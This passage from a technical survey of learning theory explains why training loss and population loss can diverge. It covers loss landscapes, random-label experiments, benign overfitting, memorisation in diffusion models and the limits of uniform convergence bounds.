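at every point of the ball at once, and that the Hessians differ by at most τ times as much. Here C depends on the confidence level and the problem, and τ measures how much the derivatives of the loss vary between examples. The result needs at least C p log p examples. It also needs the gradient for a single example to have thin tails, so that extreme values are very rare, and a Hessian that does not change too abruptly as w moves.

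The proof uses the union bound again. The number of grid points needed to cover a p-dimensional ball is exponential in p, so its logarithm is roughly proportional to p. The limit on how fast the Hessian can change extends the bound to the points between grid points. If we leave out τ and C, the rate √(p log n / n) is 0.30 for 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, and 0.037 with a million examples.

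This limits where the stationary points of L_n, the points where its gradient is zero, can be. The empirical gradient cannot be zero where the population gradient is longer than the possible error, so the stationary points of L_n must lie where the population surface is nearly level. What happens there depends on the curvature. Mei and colleagues call a surface (ε, η)-strongly Morse if its gradient is longer than ε on the edge of the ball and, wherever the gradient has length at most ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least η in absolute value. The curve w² satisfies the curvature condition with η = 2. The curve w⁴ does not satisfy it for any positive η, because its slope and curvature are both zero at w = 0. An arbitrarily small disturbance can turn that stationary point into several.

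If the population loss is strongly Morse and n is at least

4C p log n × (the larger of τ²/ε² and τ⁴/η²),

then with high probability the stationary points of the two surfaces correspond one to one. Minima correspond to minima, and saddle points correspond to saddle points with the same number of downward directions. With somewhat more data in some cases, each pair is also at most (2τ/η) √(C p log n / n) apart. In the wavy example, τ is about 1,000 and η is 2, so τ⁴/η² is 250 billion, the same number as before. The correspondence does arrive eventually, but very late, because the loss of each single example is so steep.

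Mei and colleagues applied the theory to a classifier with a smooth threshold, to regression with a loss that limits the influence of outliers, and to a mixture of two bell curves with unknown centres. In the first two problems, the empirical loss has a single local minimum once n exceeds a constant times p log p, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast from any starting point in a large region. The mixture has two equally good minima, which differ only in the order of the centres.

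For some problems, it is enough to compare the empirical and population gradients in one direction. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (2021) gives an example with a true parameter vector w*, comparing only the components of the two gradients along the line to w*. This is enough to prove that every stationary point of the empirical loss within the region lies close to w*, at a distance that shrinks roughly as √(p/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

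Large neural networks break several of these assumptions. With a million parameters and 10,000 examples, √(p log n / n) is about 30, and there are far fewer than p log p examples. Mei and colleagues do cover some problems with more parameters than examples, but only when the true parameter vector has few non-zero entries and the training loss includes a penalty that favours such vectors. Networks also have symmetries, which create flat directions and so violate the strongly Morse condition. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. The kink at zero means the Hessian does not exist everywhere.

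### Flat directions

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, and the target is x, with x standard normal. The population loss is (ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum, and doubling a while halving b leaves the loss unchanged. At a = b = 1, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are 4 and 0. In a ReLU network, doubling any hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights likewise leaves the network's output unchanged.

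*The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2019) replaces the strongly Morse condition with a weaker one, which requires only the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian to be at least η in absolute value wherever the gradient is small. A saddle point may therefore have any number of zero eigenvalues, provided that the surface curves clearly downwards in at least one direction. If the gradients of the population and empirical losses are within ε/2 of each other and their Hessians are within η/2, the nearly level part of the population surface divides into separate regions. Each region contains at most one local minimum of the population loss, and the empirical loss has a local minimum there exactly when the population loss does.

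One application is phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal x* from measurements that have lost their signs. Each measurement is the square of the inner product between x* and a random vector. With squared-error loss, the population surface has minima at x* and −x*. It also has saddle points on a sphere perpendicular to x*, and moving along that sphere leaves the loss unchanged. The new condition permits these flat directions, which the strongly Morse condition rules out.

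Flat directions at a minimum still violate this condition, as in the case of ab = 1. Li and colleagues met this problem in matrix sensing, where the aim is to recover a matrix X = UUᵀ from random linear measurements. Rotating the columns of U among themselves leaves UUᵀ unchanged, so they treated all rotated versions of U as one point and studied the loss on the resulting space. The equivalent for the tiny network is to describe each model by the product m = ab. The loss is then (m − 1)², which has curvature 2 at its minimum. This approach works only for symmetries that can be written down and removed. Networks can have other flat directions. For example, when a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights don't affect the output. Such singular models need a different theory.

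### Kinks

Without smoothness, the transfer from population to empirical surface can fail however large the sample is. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, give a one-parameter example. Each data point is a standard normal number α, and the loss at parameter t is −t² + α|t|. The population loss is −t², which has a maximum at t = 0. The empirical loss is −t² + a|t|, where a is the sample average of α. If a is positive, a|t| outweighs t² near zero, so the empirical loss has a local minimum where the population loss has its maximum. This happens with probability 1/2 for every sample size.

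More data makes the dip shallower but no less likely. The surface rises from t = 0 to a rim at t = a/2, where its height is a²/4. With 10,000 examples, a typically has a magnitude of about 0.01, so the rim is about 0.005 from t = 0 and 0.000025 high.

Their main theorem concerns phase retrieval with the absolute error in place of the squared error, which makes the method more robust to bad measurements. The population loss is again benign, because its only local minima are x* and −x*, and every other stationary point has a direction in which the loss curves downwards. But for any fixed number of parameters p ≥ 4, the probability that the empirical loss has a spurious local minimum stays above 0.136 as n grows to infinity. The expected number of such minima grows at least in proportion to n^(p/2 − 1). In simulations with p = 4 and between 12 and 64 measurements, more than half of the random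 problems had at least one spurious local minimum.

The spurious minima did little harm in practice. Wang and colleagues ran gradient descent with added noise on problems with 100 parameters, starting at various distances from the sphere of saddle points near which the theorem locates these minima. The recovery rate for x* rose sharply at around four measurements per parameter, and recovery was common beyond that. So the benign shape of the population surface cannot fully explain why such methods work. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but it shows that a proof for smooth losses need not carry over to a network with kinks.

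### Escaping minima that only the sample created

*On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) asks when a training method can find an approximate local minimum of the population loss by evaluating only the empirical loss, even if that point does not minimize the empirical loss. The paper assumes that the population loss is smooth and that the empirical loss stays within ν of it everywhere. The empirical loss may have kinks and any number of spurious minima. The target is a point where the norm of the population gradient is less than ε and the population loss curves downwards by at most a constant times √ε in any direction.

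Their algorithm evaluates the empirical loss at w and at random points around it, and uses the differences to estimate a gradient. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed version of the empirical loss, whose value at w is the mean of the empirical loss over a narrow Gaussian distribution centred at w. The algorithm adds a little noise to each step to avoid getting stuck at saddle points.

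Blurring works well on the wavy curve w² + 0.01 sin(1000w). A cloud with standard deviation 0.005 covers several waves, so averaging over it shrinks their height from 0.01 to about 0.00000004. The w² part keeps its shape and rises by a constant 0.000025, so the blurred curve has a single minimum.

Jin and colleagues prove that the method succeeds with a polynomial number of evaluations if ν is at most of order ε^1.5/p. For p = 100 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constants, that limit is 10⁻⁵, whereas an earlier guarantee required ν to be of order ε²/p⁸, or 10⁻²⁰. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. If ν exceeds their limit by only a logarithmic factor, there are pairs of surfaces on which every algorithm that makes polynomially many evaluations fails with high probability. With unlimited evaluations, an exhaustive search can succeed with ν of order ε^1.5, but at a larger constant multiple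 of ε^1.5 there are pairs of surfaces on which every algorithm fails. Between the two limits, the empirical surface contains enough information to locate a good point, but finding that point can take exponentially many evaluations.

If the heights converge at a rate of about √(p/n), reaching the required closeness of ν = 0.00001 with 100 parameters takes about a trillion examples. But the lower bound is for the worst case, and real empirical surfaces may be much easier than the ones in its proof.

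### When examples and parameters grow together

The results of Mei and colleagues need more than p log p examples. If n is a fixed multiple of p, the rate √(p log n / n) does not shrink as the problem grows. This regime matters in practice because scaling laws for AI models imply that performance is best when the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of samples, as Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026) point out in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*.

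They count the local minima directly, using a formula that Mark Kac and Stephen Rice developed in the 1940s. For a random function g of one variable, the expected number of zeros in an interval is the integral over w of

(the probability density of g(w) at 0) × E[|g′(w)|, given that g(w) = 0].

If g is the slope of the empirical loss, its zeros are the stationary points, and counting only those with positive curvature gives the number of minima. Asgari and colleagues extend this count to models with many parameters, for normally distributed inputs and models that depend on them through a fixed number of weighted sums. This includes networks with one small hidden layer. The number of minima can be exponentially large in n, so they bound the exponential rate at which its expected value grows or shrinks. If the expected number of minima with some property, such as a high estimation error, shrinks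 exponentially, then with high probability there are none. But a large expected number does not imply that a typical sample has any such minima, because a few rare samples with enormous numbers of them can raise the average.

For strictly convex losses, the minimum provably has predictable properties, including its prediction error. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (Montanari and Saeed, 2026) extends this result to non-convex losses when the ratio n/p is above a certain constant. All the local minima that the theorem covers then have nearly the same training loss and distance from the true parameters. Montanari and Saeed expect that there is only one minimum but have not proved it. Their theorem shows that a user would gain almost nothing by searching for a better local minimum, although the training loss need not be close to the population loss in this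 regime.

They tested the prediction on regression with Tukey's loss, which stops increasing once an error passes a set size. For each of 30 data sets with 200 parameters, they ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points. Above a threshold in n/p, the number of examples per parameter, the runs on each data set ended at the same minimum, and below it they ended far apart. The threshold depends on the noise, and its exact position is a conjecture based on heuristic arguments. The proof needs many more examples than that. For regression with a loss that depends only on the prediction error, the theorem's sufficient condition cannot hold with fewer than about 90 examples per parameter.

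## Models with equal training loss and unequal population loss

When a model has more parameters than examples, its training loss can be zero at infinitely many parameter settings, and the population loss can differ greatly between them. Two parameters and one example are enough to produce this. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let the target be y = x₁, without noise. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is the squared error. The error on an example is (w₁ − 1)x₁ + w₂x₂, so the population loss is

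L(w) = (w₁ − 1)² + w₂².

The single training point is x = (1, 1) with y = 1. The training loss is therefore (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The table shows where gradient descent ends from four starting points.

| Start (w₁, w₂) | End (w₁, w₂) | Training loss at the end | Population loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
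| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (2.5, −2.5) | (3, −2) | 0 | 8 |

The gradient of the training loss has two equal components, so each step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. All four starts have w₁ + w₂ = 0, so with the same step size, the four runs have identical training losses at every step, falling from 1 to 0, although one ends with a perfect model and another with a population loss of 8.

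Gradient descent started from zero reaches the exact fit with the smallest weights. A training procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of the models that fit and not others. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a widespread belief that this bias is a key factor in how well neural networks generalise. Whether it helps depends on the target. Here the population loss falls from 1 to 0.5. The same run would end at a loss of 0 if the target were (x₁ + x₂)/2 and at 12.5 if it were 3x₁ − 2x₂, although all three targets agree with the training point.

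### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same architectures again with the same settings. A version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters, trained without regularisation, classified 100% of the training images correctly in both cases. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

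Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true labels. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the researchers had scrambled or replaced with random noise. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on more than a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs of dimension d, which is about 103,000 parameters for CIFAR-10.

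These results undermined a family of explanations. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on average. If the class can fit them perfectly, the measure is at its maximum and the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is useless. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound fails in the same way. Uniform stability, which measures how far replacing one example can change the trained model's loss, does not depend on the labels. Any guarantee that is the same for both runs must allow for the gap of 90 percentage points in the random-label run, so it cannot explain the gap of 14 points in the other. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues in reverse that if the class of models were effectively simple, the random labels would have caused a high training error.

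Zhang and colleagues also tested whether explicit regularisation could be the explanation. The Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the test set when trained with random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Removing both lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points.

The experiment does not rule out guarantees that depend on the labels. Wilson argues that existing theory of this kind already explains the results. Nagarajan and Kolter found cases where uniform convergence fails even for the models that training reaches. The experiment also does not compare two solutions to the same problem, because changing the labels changed both the training set and the data distribution.

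Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, compared networks trained on the same images from different starting points. They copied each training image several times, blanked out random pixels in the copies and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then trained it further on the original images with the true labels. Other networks learned the true labels from an ordinary random start. The table gives the results for ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10. Average training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

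| Method of training on the true labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With altered copies of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With altered copies and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

The first row shows the pattern of the one-point example in an image network. Two models fit the same 50,000 labels exactly, but their test accuracies differ by almost 29 points. The distances also follow that example. Starting from parameters trained on random labels, plain gradient descent moved them by only about 21% of their final length, against 95% from a random start, making the smallest change that fitted the true labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than previously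 thought. Their results support this for a bad start, but plain training from an ordinary start still reaches 84.8%, so some of the test accuracy comes from the usual random start.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on new images, and found that the first stage could help or hurt. When it hurt, this was because the later layers had become too specialised.

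### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

The CIFAR-10 labels are mostly correct, so fitting them exactly doesn't necessarily mean fitting noise. But models can also fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which is surprising given the classical advice against overfitting. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

The regression problem from the first section, where the slope fitted to three examples was 5/3 and had a population loss of 1.111, can illustrate this. Suppose the model also has K inputs unrelated to y, which are independent normal variables with a total variance of 0.1 for any K. Each has its own weight. Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero, so if several sets of weights fit the examples exactly, it finds the one with the smallest weights.

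With K = 2 there are three parameters for three examples and just one exact fit. The weights on the two junk inputs have to make up whatever the slope leaves unexplained, which usually requires them to be large. On a new example the junk inputs take new values, so the same weights produce errors. The expected square of the junk inputs' contribution to the prediction exceeds 5 for half of all draws of the training junk, and its average over draws is infinite.

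With K = 1,000 there are infinitely many exact fits, and the smallest one divides the work among a thousand tiny weights. On each training example their contributions add up to exactly the leftover error. On a new example they have unrelated signs and mostly cancel, leaving a squared error of about 2.34/1,000, or 0.002. The slope hardly suffers. The junk values of two different training examples are almost uncorrelated, and in that case the fit gives x the slope

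w = 10/(6 + 0.1) = 1.64,

which is what an explicit penalty of 0.1w² on the sum of squared errors would have given. The training loss is zero, and the population loss is about 1.13, almost as good as without the junk.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. One part of the fitted function is smooth and captures the signal. The other part consists of narrow spikes at the training points, which fit the noise and have almost no effect elsewhere.

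A model can fit noise exactly with little harm to its population loss only if the inputs vary in the right way. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions for an example in which the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and slightly in many others. As the number of examples n grows, the number of weak directions must grow faster than n. Their total variance, divided by n, must go to zero, but more slowly than exponentially. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when the true relationship is not linear, the smallest-norm linear model that fits the training data exactly is generally worse than the best linear model, however favourable the inputs are. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) still describes the theory as most complete for linear models when the true relationship is linear.

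The three values of K also trace most of the double descent curve. As a model gets larger, its test error typically falls, then rises to a peak at the size where it can just fit the training set, and then falls again. There are very few ways to fit the training set exactly at the peak, but many beyond it. In this example, the second descent brings the error down only to slightly above the original 1.111, because the junk inputs carry no information. In real networks, additional parameters can also capture more of the signal, and the largest models often perform best.

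Because the peak depends on the ratio of parameters to examples, a larger sample can also raise test error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies a model of fixed size whose test error rises as the number of examples approaches the number of parameters. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the curve with ResNet18 networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels made wrong. Belkin and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2019, but Wilson traces it to about three decades earlier and points out that linear models show it too.

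Practitioners seldom encounter the peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it is not expected when training stops early, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. The second descent still matters here because the training loss is zero throughout it, so only data from outside the training set can show that the larger models are better.

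### Diffusion models

In regression, the training loss does not constrain predictions between the training points, and a suitable implicit bias can lead to good predictions there. Diffusion models, which generate images, do not have this freedom. To train one, engineers add random noise to training images and fit a network to recover the originals, usually with the squared error. To generate an image, they start with pure noise and apply the network repeatedly at decreasing noise levels.

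Let a noisy image be u = x + σz, where x is a clean image, z is standard normal noise and σ is the noise level. (Some versions also shrink x, which does not change the argument.) We can work out the best prediction of x under squared error in three steps.

1. For each u, the prediction that minimises the expected squared error is the expected value of x given u.
2. The training loss averages over the n training images, so in that average x is always one of x₁, …, xₙ, each with probability 1/n.
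3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that u came from image k is proportional to exp(−|u − x_k|²/(2σ²)). Dividing these numbers by their sum gives weights p_k(u).

The minimiser of the training loss is therefore

p₁(u)x₁ + p₂(u)x₂ + … + pₙ(u)xₙ,

a weighted average of the training images. As σ approaches zero, almost all the weight goes to the nearest one, so generation ends at a training image. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) draws the same conclusion and notes that trained networks behave differently.

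As a one-dimensional example of how the training loss differs from the population loss, suppose that true "images" are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the training set contains only 0 and 1. At u = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the minimiser of the population loss predicts about 0.6, which is a new image. The minimiser of the training loss gives the image 1 a weight of 0.99995, so it predicts almost exactly 1. Because the noise can move a training image to any u, the training loss determines the best prediction everywhere. It therefore has only one minimiser, so implicit bias cannot affect which minimiser is reached.

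No prediction at u = 0.6 can be close to both 0.6 and 1, because its squared distances from the two add up to at least 0.4²/2 = 0.08. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) develop this observation into a theorem that holds for every architecture in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*. If the training and population losses are both close to their minimum values down to a very low noise level, the number of images must grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. The explicit constants are loose. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels and a final diffusion time of 10⁻⁵, which is common in practice, the lower bound is less than one image. At 10⁻⁷ and an intrinsic dimension of 30, it is about 35 billion.

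*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies double descent when training uses a fixed number m of noisy versions of each image. In a simplified network that can be analysed exactly, overfitting is benign when m = 1, which is ordinary regression, but already harmful when m = 2. As m increases, the peak in test loss moves to larger models, and beyond the peak the loss settles above its earlier minimum. The implicit bias works as usual, but it leads towards the best denoiser for the training images, which is the wrong target. Experiments on photographs of faces, with networks of up to 240 million parameters, gave consistent results. Large models were still best when training stopped early.

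### Why diffusion models do not simply copy

Useful diffusion models must therefore stop well short of the minimum of their training loss, and most do. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when copying begins. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. A network with four million parameters produced good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly ten million for 32,768.

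At 512 images per step and 300 steps per training image, the network trains on each image about 150,000 times before it begins copying. Urfin and colleagues put the figure at about 2,000 for a well-known diffusion model on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because Bonnaire and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which needs far more steps than Adam, the optimiser most practitioners use.

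When every step used all the images, the time before copying began still grew in proportion to the size of the set, so repeating each image more often in smaller sets does not explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. The denoiser that copies changes abruptly between training images, while the one that minimises the population loss is smoother, and networks learn smooth functions first. In a simplified network, they derived a short time scale for learning the smooth part and a long one, proportional to the number of training images, for the abrupt part. With enough training images, a given network cannot represent the abrupt function and does not copy however long it trains.

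Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed on CIFAR-10, with 2,048 to 16,384 images, that the delay before memorisation is proportional to the number of training images. They think this largely explains why models trained on large data sets don't memorise, and that the open question is what the models learn before memorisation would begin. Limited capacity alone cannot answer this question, because larger networks in their experiments produced better images before copying began, though they also began copying sooner. Smaller batches and larger steps had the same two effects.

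Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues find that a network can overfit without copying its training images. In their very wide networks, with about as many images as pixels, the population loss is lowest early in training. Much later, the training loss approaches zero because the network has fitted a narrow bump around each training image. Away from the bumps, the network has lost what it learned about the images and predicts as if its input were pure noise. It still doesn't produce copies, because generation rarely passes near a bump. The training time needed for copying grows faster than any fixed power of the number of pixels. However, these networks can generate only images that follow a normal distribution, so the results are weak evidence about models trained on photographs.

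A model can also become biased towards its training data before the test loss reaches its minimum, so stopping at the minimum is not fully safe. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared pairs of models trained on separate sets of faces. The images from each pair were most alike before the minimum. They then became less alike, and closer to each model's own training images, while the test loss was still falling. A better estimate of the population loss would not have revealed this change.

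### The optimiser or the volume of good solutions

Many parameter settings can fit the training data, yet ordinary training often finds ones that generalise well. One explanation is that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards such settings. The other, the volume hypothesis, is that they occupy most of the space of exact fits, so almost any method of finding a fit would work. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022 and tested it with guess-and-check, which draws parameters at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. They concluded that generalisation does not depend on the implicit bias of gradient descent.

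In the one-point example, the two accounts make the same prediction. Random sampling draws w₁ and w₂ from standard normal distributions and keeps only draws with w₁ + w₂ extremely close to 1. On that line the population loss is (1 − (w₁ − w₂))²/2, and w₁ − w₂ has mean 0 and variance 2, so the average loss is 1.5. Gradient descent from zero reaches 0.5, which appears much better. But gradient descent from the same normal distribution preserves w₁ − w₂ and also averages 1.5, so the advantage came entirely from the small starting weights. The two methods can differ only where the model is not linear in its parameters, and even there an experiment has to match the starting distributions.

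Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with attention to this point and found that guess-and-check did worse. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss. Guess-and-check only works on tiny problems, because a random labelling of even 32 examples in two classes is right with probability 2⁻³², about one in four billion. Peleg and Hein used no more than 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the volumes with methods from molecular dynamics and used more data. In many of their models, most of the networks that fit the training data well, measured by volume, did at least as well on test data as networks trained with well-tuned gradient descent,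 although in one case this stopped being true for wide networks.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting networks. They estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. They tried three architectures, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, on two sets of small images, with 30, 300 or 600 training examples. The advantage of gradient training over randomly choosing a network that fits the training data exactly generally shrank as the training set grew. This plausibly explains the disagreement, but networks with two-valued weights and at most 600 training examples are far from modern practice.

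In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove for a simple setting that guess-and-check generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. In that setting, gradient descent provably generalises better than guess-and-check when networks are wide.

Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation. To say that good solutions are common is close to restating that a random solution is usually good, and which solutions are good depends on the test data. They prefer to start from the finding that random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. This leads to a bound, which *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves in a more careful form. If a random network fits the sample with probability p, guess-and-check tries about 1/p networks before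 it succeeds. The union bound over those networks then limits the population error to roughly

(log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples, p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05, that is 0.7%. If the labels are coin flips and p is about 2⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 69%, which is worse than guessing. Unlike the measures that failed in 2016, this one can separate true labels from random ones. But nobody can estimate a probability like 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by drawing networks at random, and for networks trained by gradient descent the bound applies only to the extent that they resemble random exact fits. Singular learning theory approaches the same volume through the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly it shrinks as the tolerance on the loss is tightened.

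## What can be guaranteed from the training data alone

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a network trained on the sample. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound does apply, but it is useless for large networks. After Zhang and colleagues fitted networks to random labels, theorists turned to bounds that depend on the particular network that training produces. They hoped to find some measure by which networks trained on real labels would be simple and those trained on random labels would not.

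### Bounds that grow with the training set

Many of these bounds measure simplicity by the size of the weights. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a typical one limits a classifier's population error to

(share of training examples with margin below γ) + constant × complexity / (γ√n).

The margin of an example is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. The complexity combines how far the weights are from their random starting values with the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. The second term shrinks with more data only if the complexity grows more slowly than √n.

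Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how the complexity grows in practice. They trained five-layer networks on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, using one example per step. To make networks trained on different amounts of data comparable, they stopped training each one once it classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43. The distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. As a result, two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as many examples, the test error falls by more than two thirds, while the bounds grow more than sixfold.

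The bounds behaved better when each training step used more examples. Older bounds based on the number of parameters are enormous, but they at least shrink as n grows. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, considers whether the problem could come from margins that are distorted only around the training examples, and finds no strong evidence for this.

### A classifier that fails on the mirror image of its training set

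Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which the failure comes from uniform convergence itself. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and the noise coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and total variance 32. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds y times the input to the weights for every training example. It then classifies an input by the sign of its score.

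Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. The classifier labels an example correctly when its score times the true label is positive. The signal weights are 2nu, so the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to this product for every example. The noise's contribution depends on whether the weights contain that example's noise.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Total | Result |
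|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | right |
| New | 4 | 0, with standard deviation 1 | about 4 | almost always right |
| From the training set, with the noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

The classifier fits its training set perfectly and misclassifies only about one new example in 26,000. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label unchanged, the same classifier misclassifies all the modified examples.

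Because the noise is symmetric around zero, the reversed data set is exactly as likely a sample as the original. A uniform convergence bound with failure probability δ excludes a set of samples with total probability at most δ. On every remaining sample, the empirical and population errors of each classifier in the class must differ by no more than the bound. If δ is 1/4, then for at least half of all samples, neither the sample nor its reversed version is excluded. For nearly all of these, the classifier trained on the sample has a population error close to 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed version. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it is close to 1.

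Each classifier fails on a different and extremely rare sample, the mirror image of its own training set, but a uniform convergence bound must discard the same collection of samples for every classifier.

Shrinking the class does not help, because Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem already covers the smallest useful class, which contains only the classifiers that training produces on the samples that remain. All of these classifiers can have a population error below some tiny ε while the bound is still at least 1 − ε. The example also reproduces the growing norms from the MNIST experiment, with a weight vector of length about 6√n that cancels the √n in the denominator of a norm-based bound.

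Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a trained neural network. The inputs were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label showed which sphere a point was on. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLUs and was trained on sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and swapped its label, which again gives a data set with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new set. Plots show that the decision boundary bulges around the training points far enough to take in the nearest point on the other sphere, but mostly runs between the spheres around new points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a very small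 one.

### What the result rules out

The theorem rules out two-sided uniform convergence bounds, which limit the difference between the two errors in both directions. On the mirror image, the empirical error is far above the population error, which is the opposite of overfitting. The theorem does not rule out a bound that limits only how far the population error can exceed the empirical error. Such a bound would hold trivially here because every classifier in the small class has a population error near zero, but one would have to know that already to use it. Nagarajan and Kolter add that existing techniques are hard to make purely one-sided. Their results do not cover training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, or methods that avoid uniform convergence, such as stability.

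We can also still bound the error of an altered classifier. If we set the noise weights to zero, the remaining classifier has few parameters, a small error and a good guarantee. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) uses this kind of substitute to bound the original classifier's error. It applies uniform convergence to the substitute and separately bounds the difference between the two classifiers' population errors. Setting the noise weights to zero requires knowing which coordinates are noise. Someone with only the training data would still have to find a suitable substitute and show that its population error is close to the original's.

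### Bounds from compression

The ordinary union bound divides the allowed failure probability equally among the models in a finite class. An unequal division can do much better. Give each model h a weight P(h), chosen before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1. If model h may fail with probability δP(h), the total failure probability is still at most δ. For losses between 0 and 1, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality then implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

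L(h) ≤ L_n(h) + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The weights P are called the prior. As Wilson emphasises, the prior need not be a correct belief about the world or play any part in training. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but does not invalidate it.

In the compression form, P(h) is 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits in a description of h. These weights add up to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. The term log(1/P(h)) then equals b log 2. For a model with a description of 10,000 bits, a million examples and 95% confidence, the added term is

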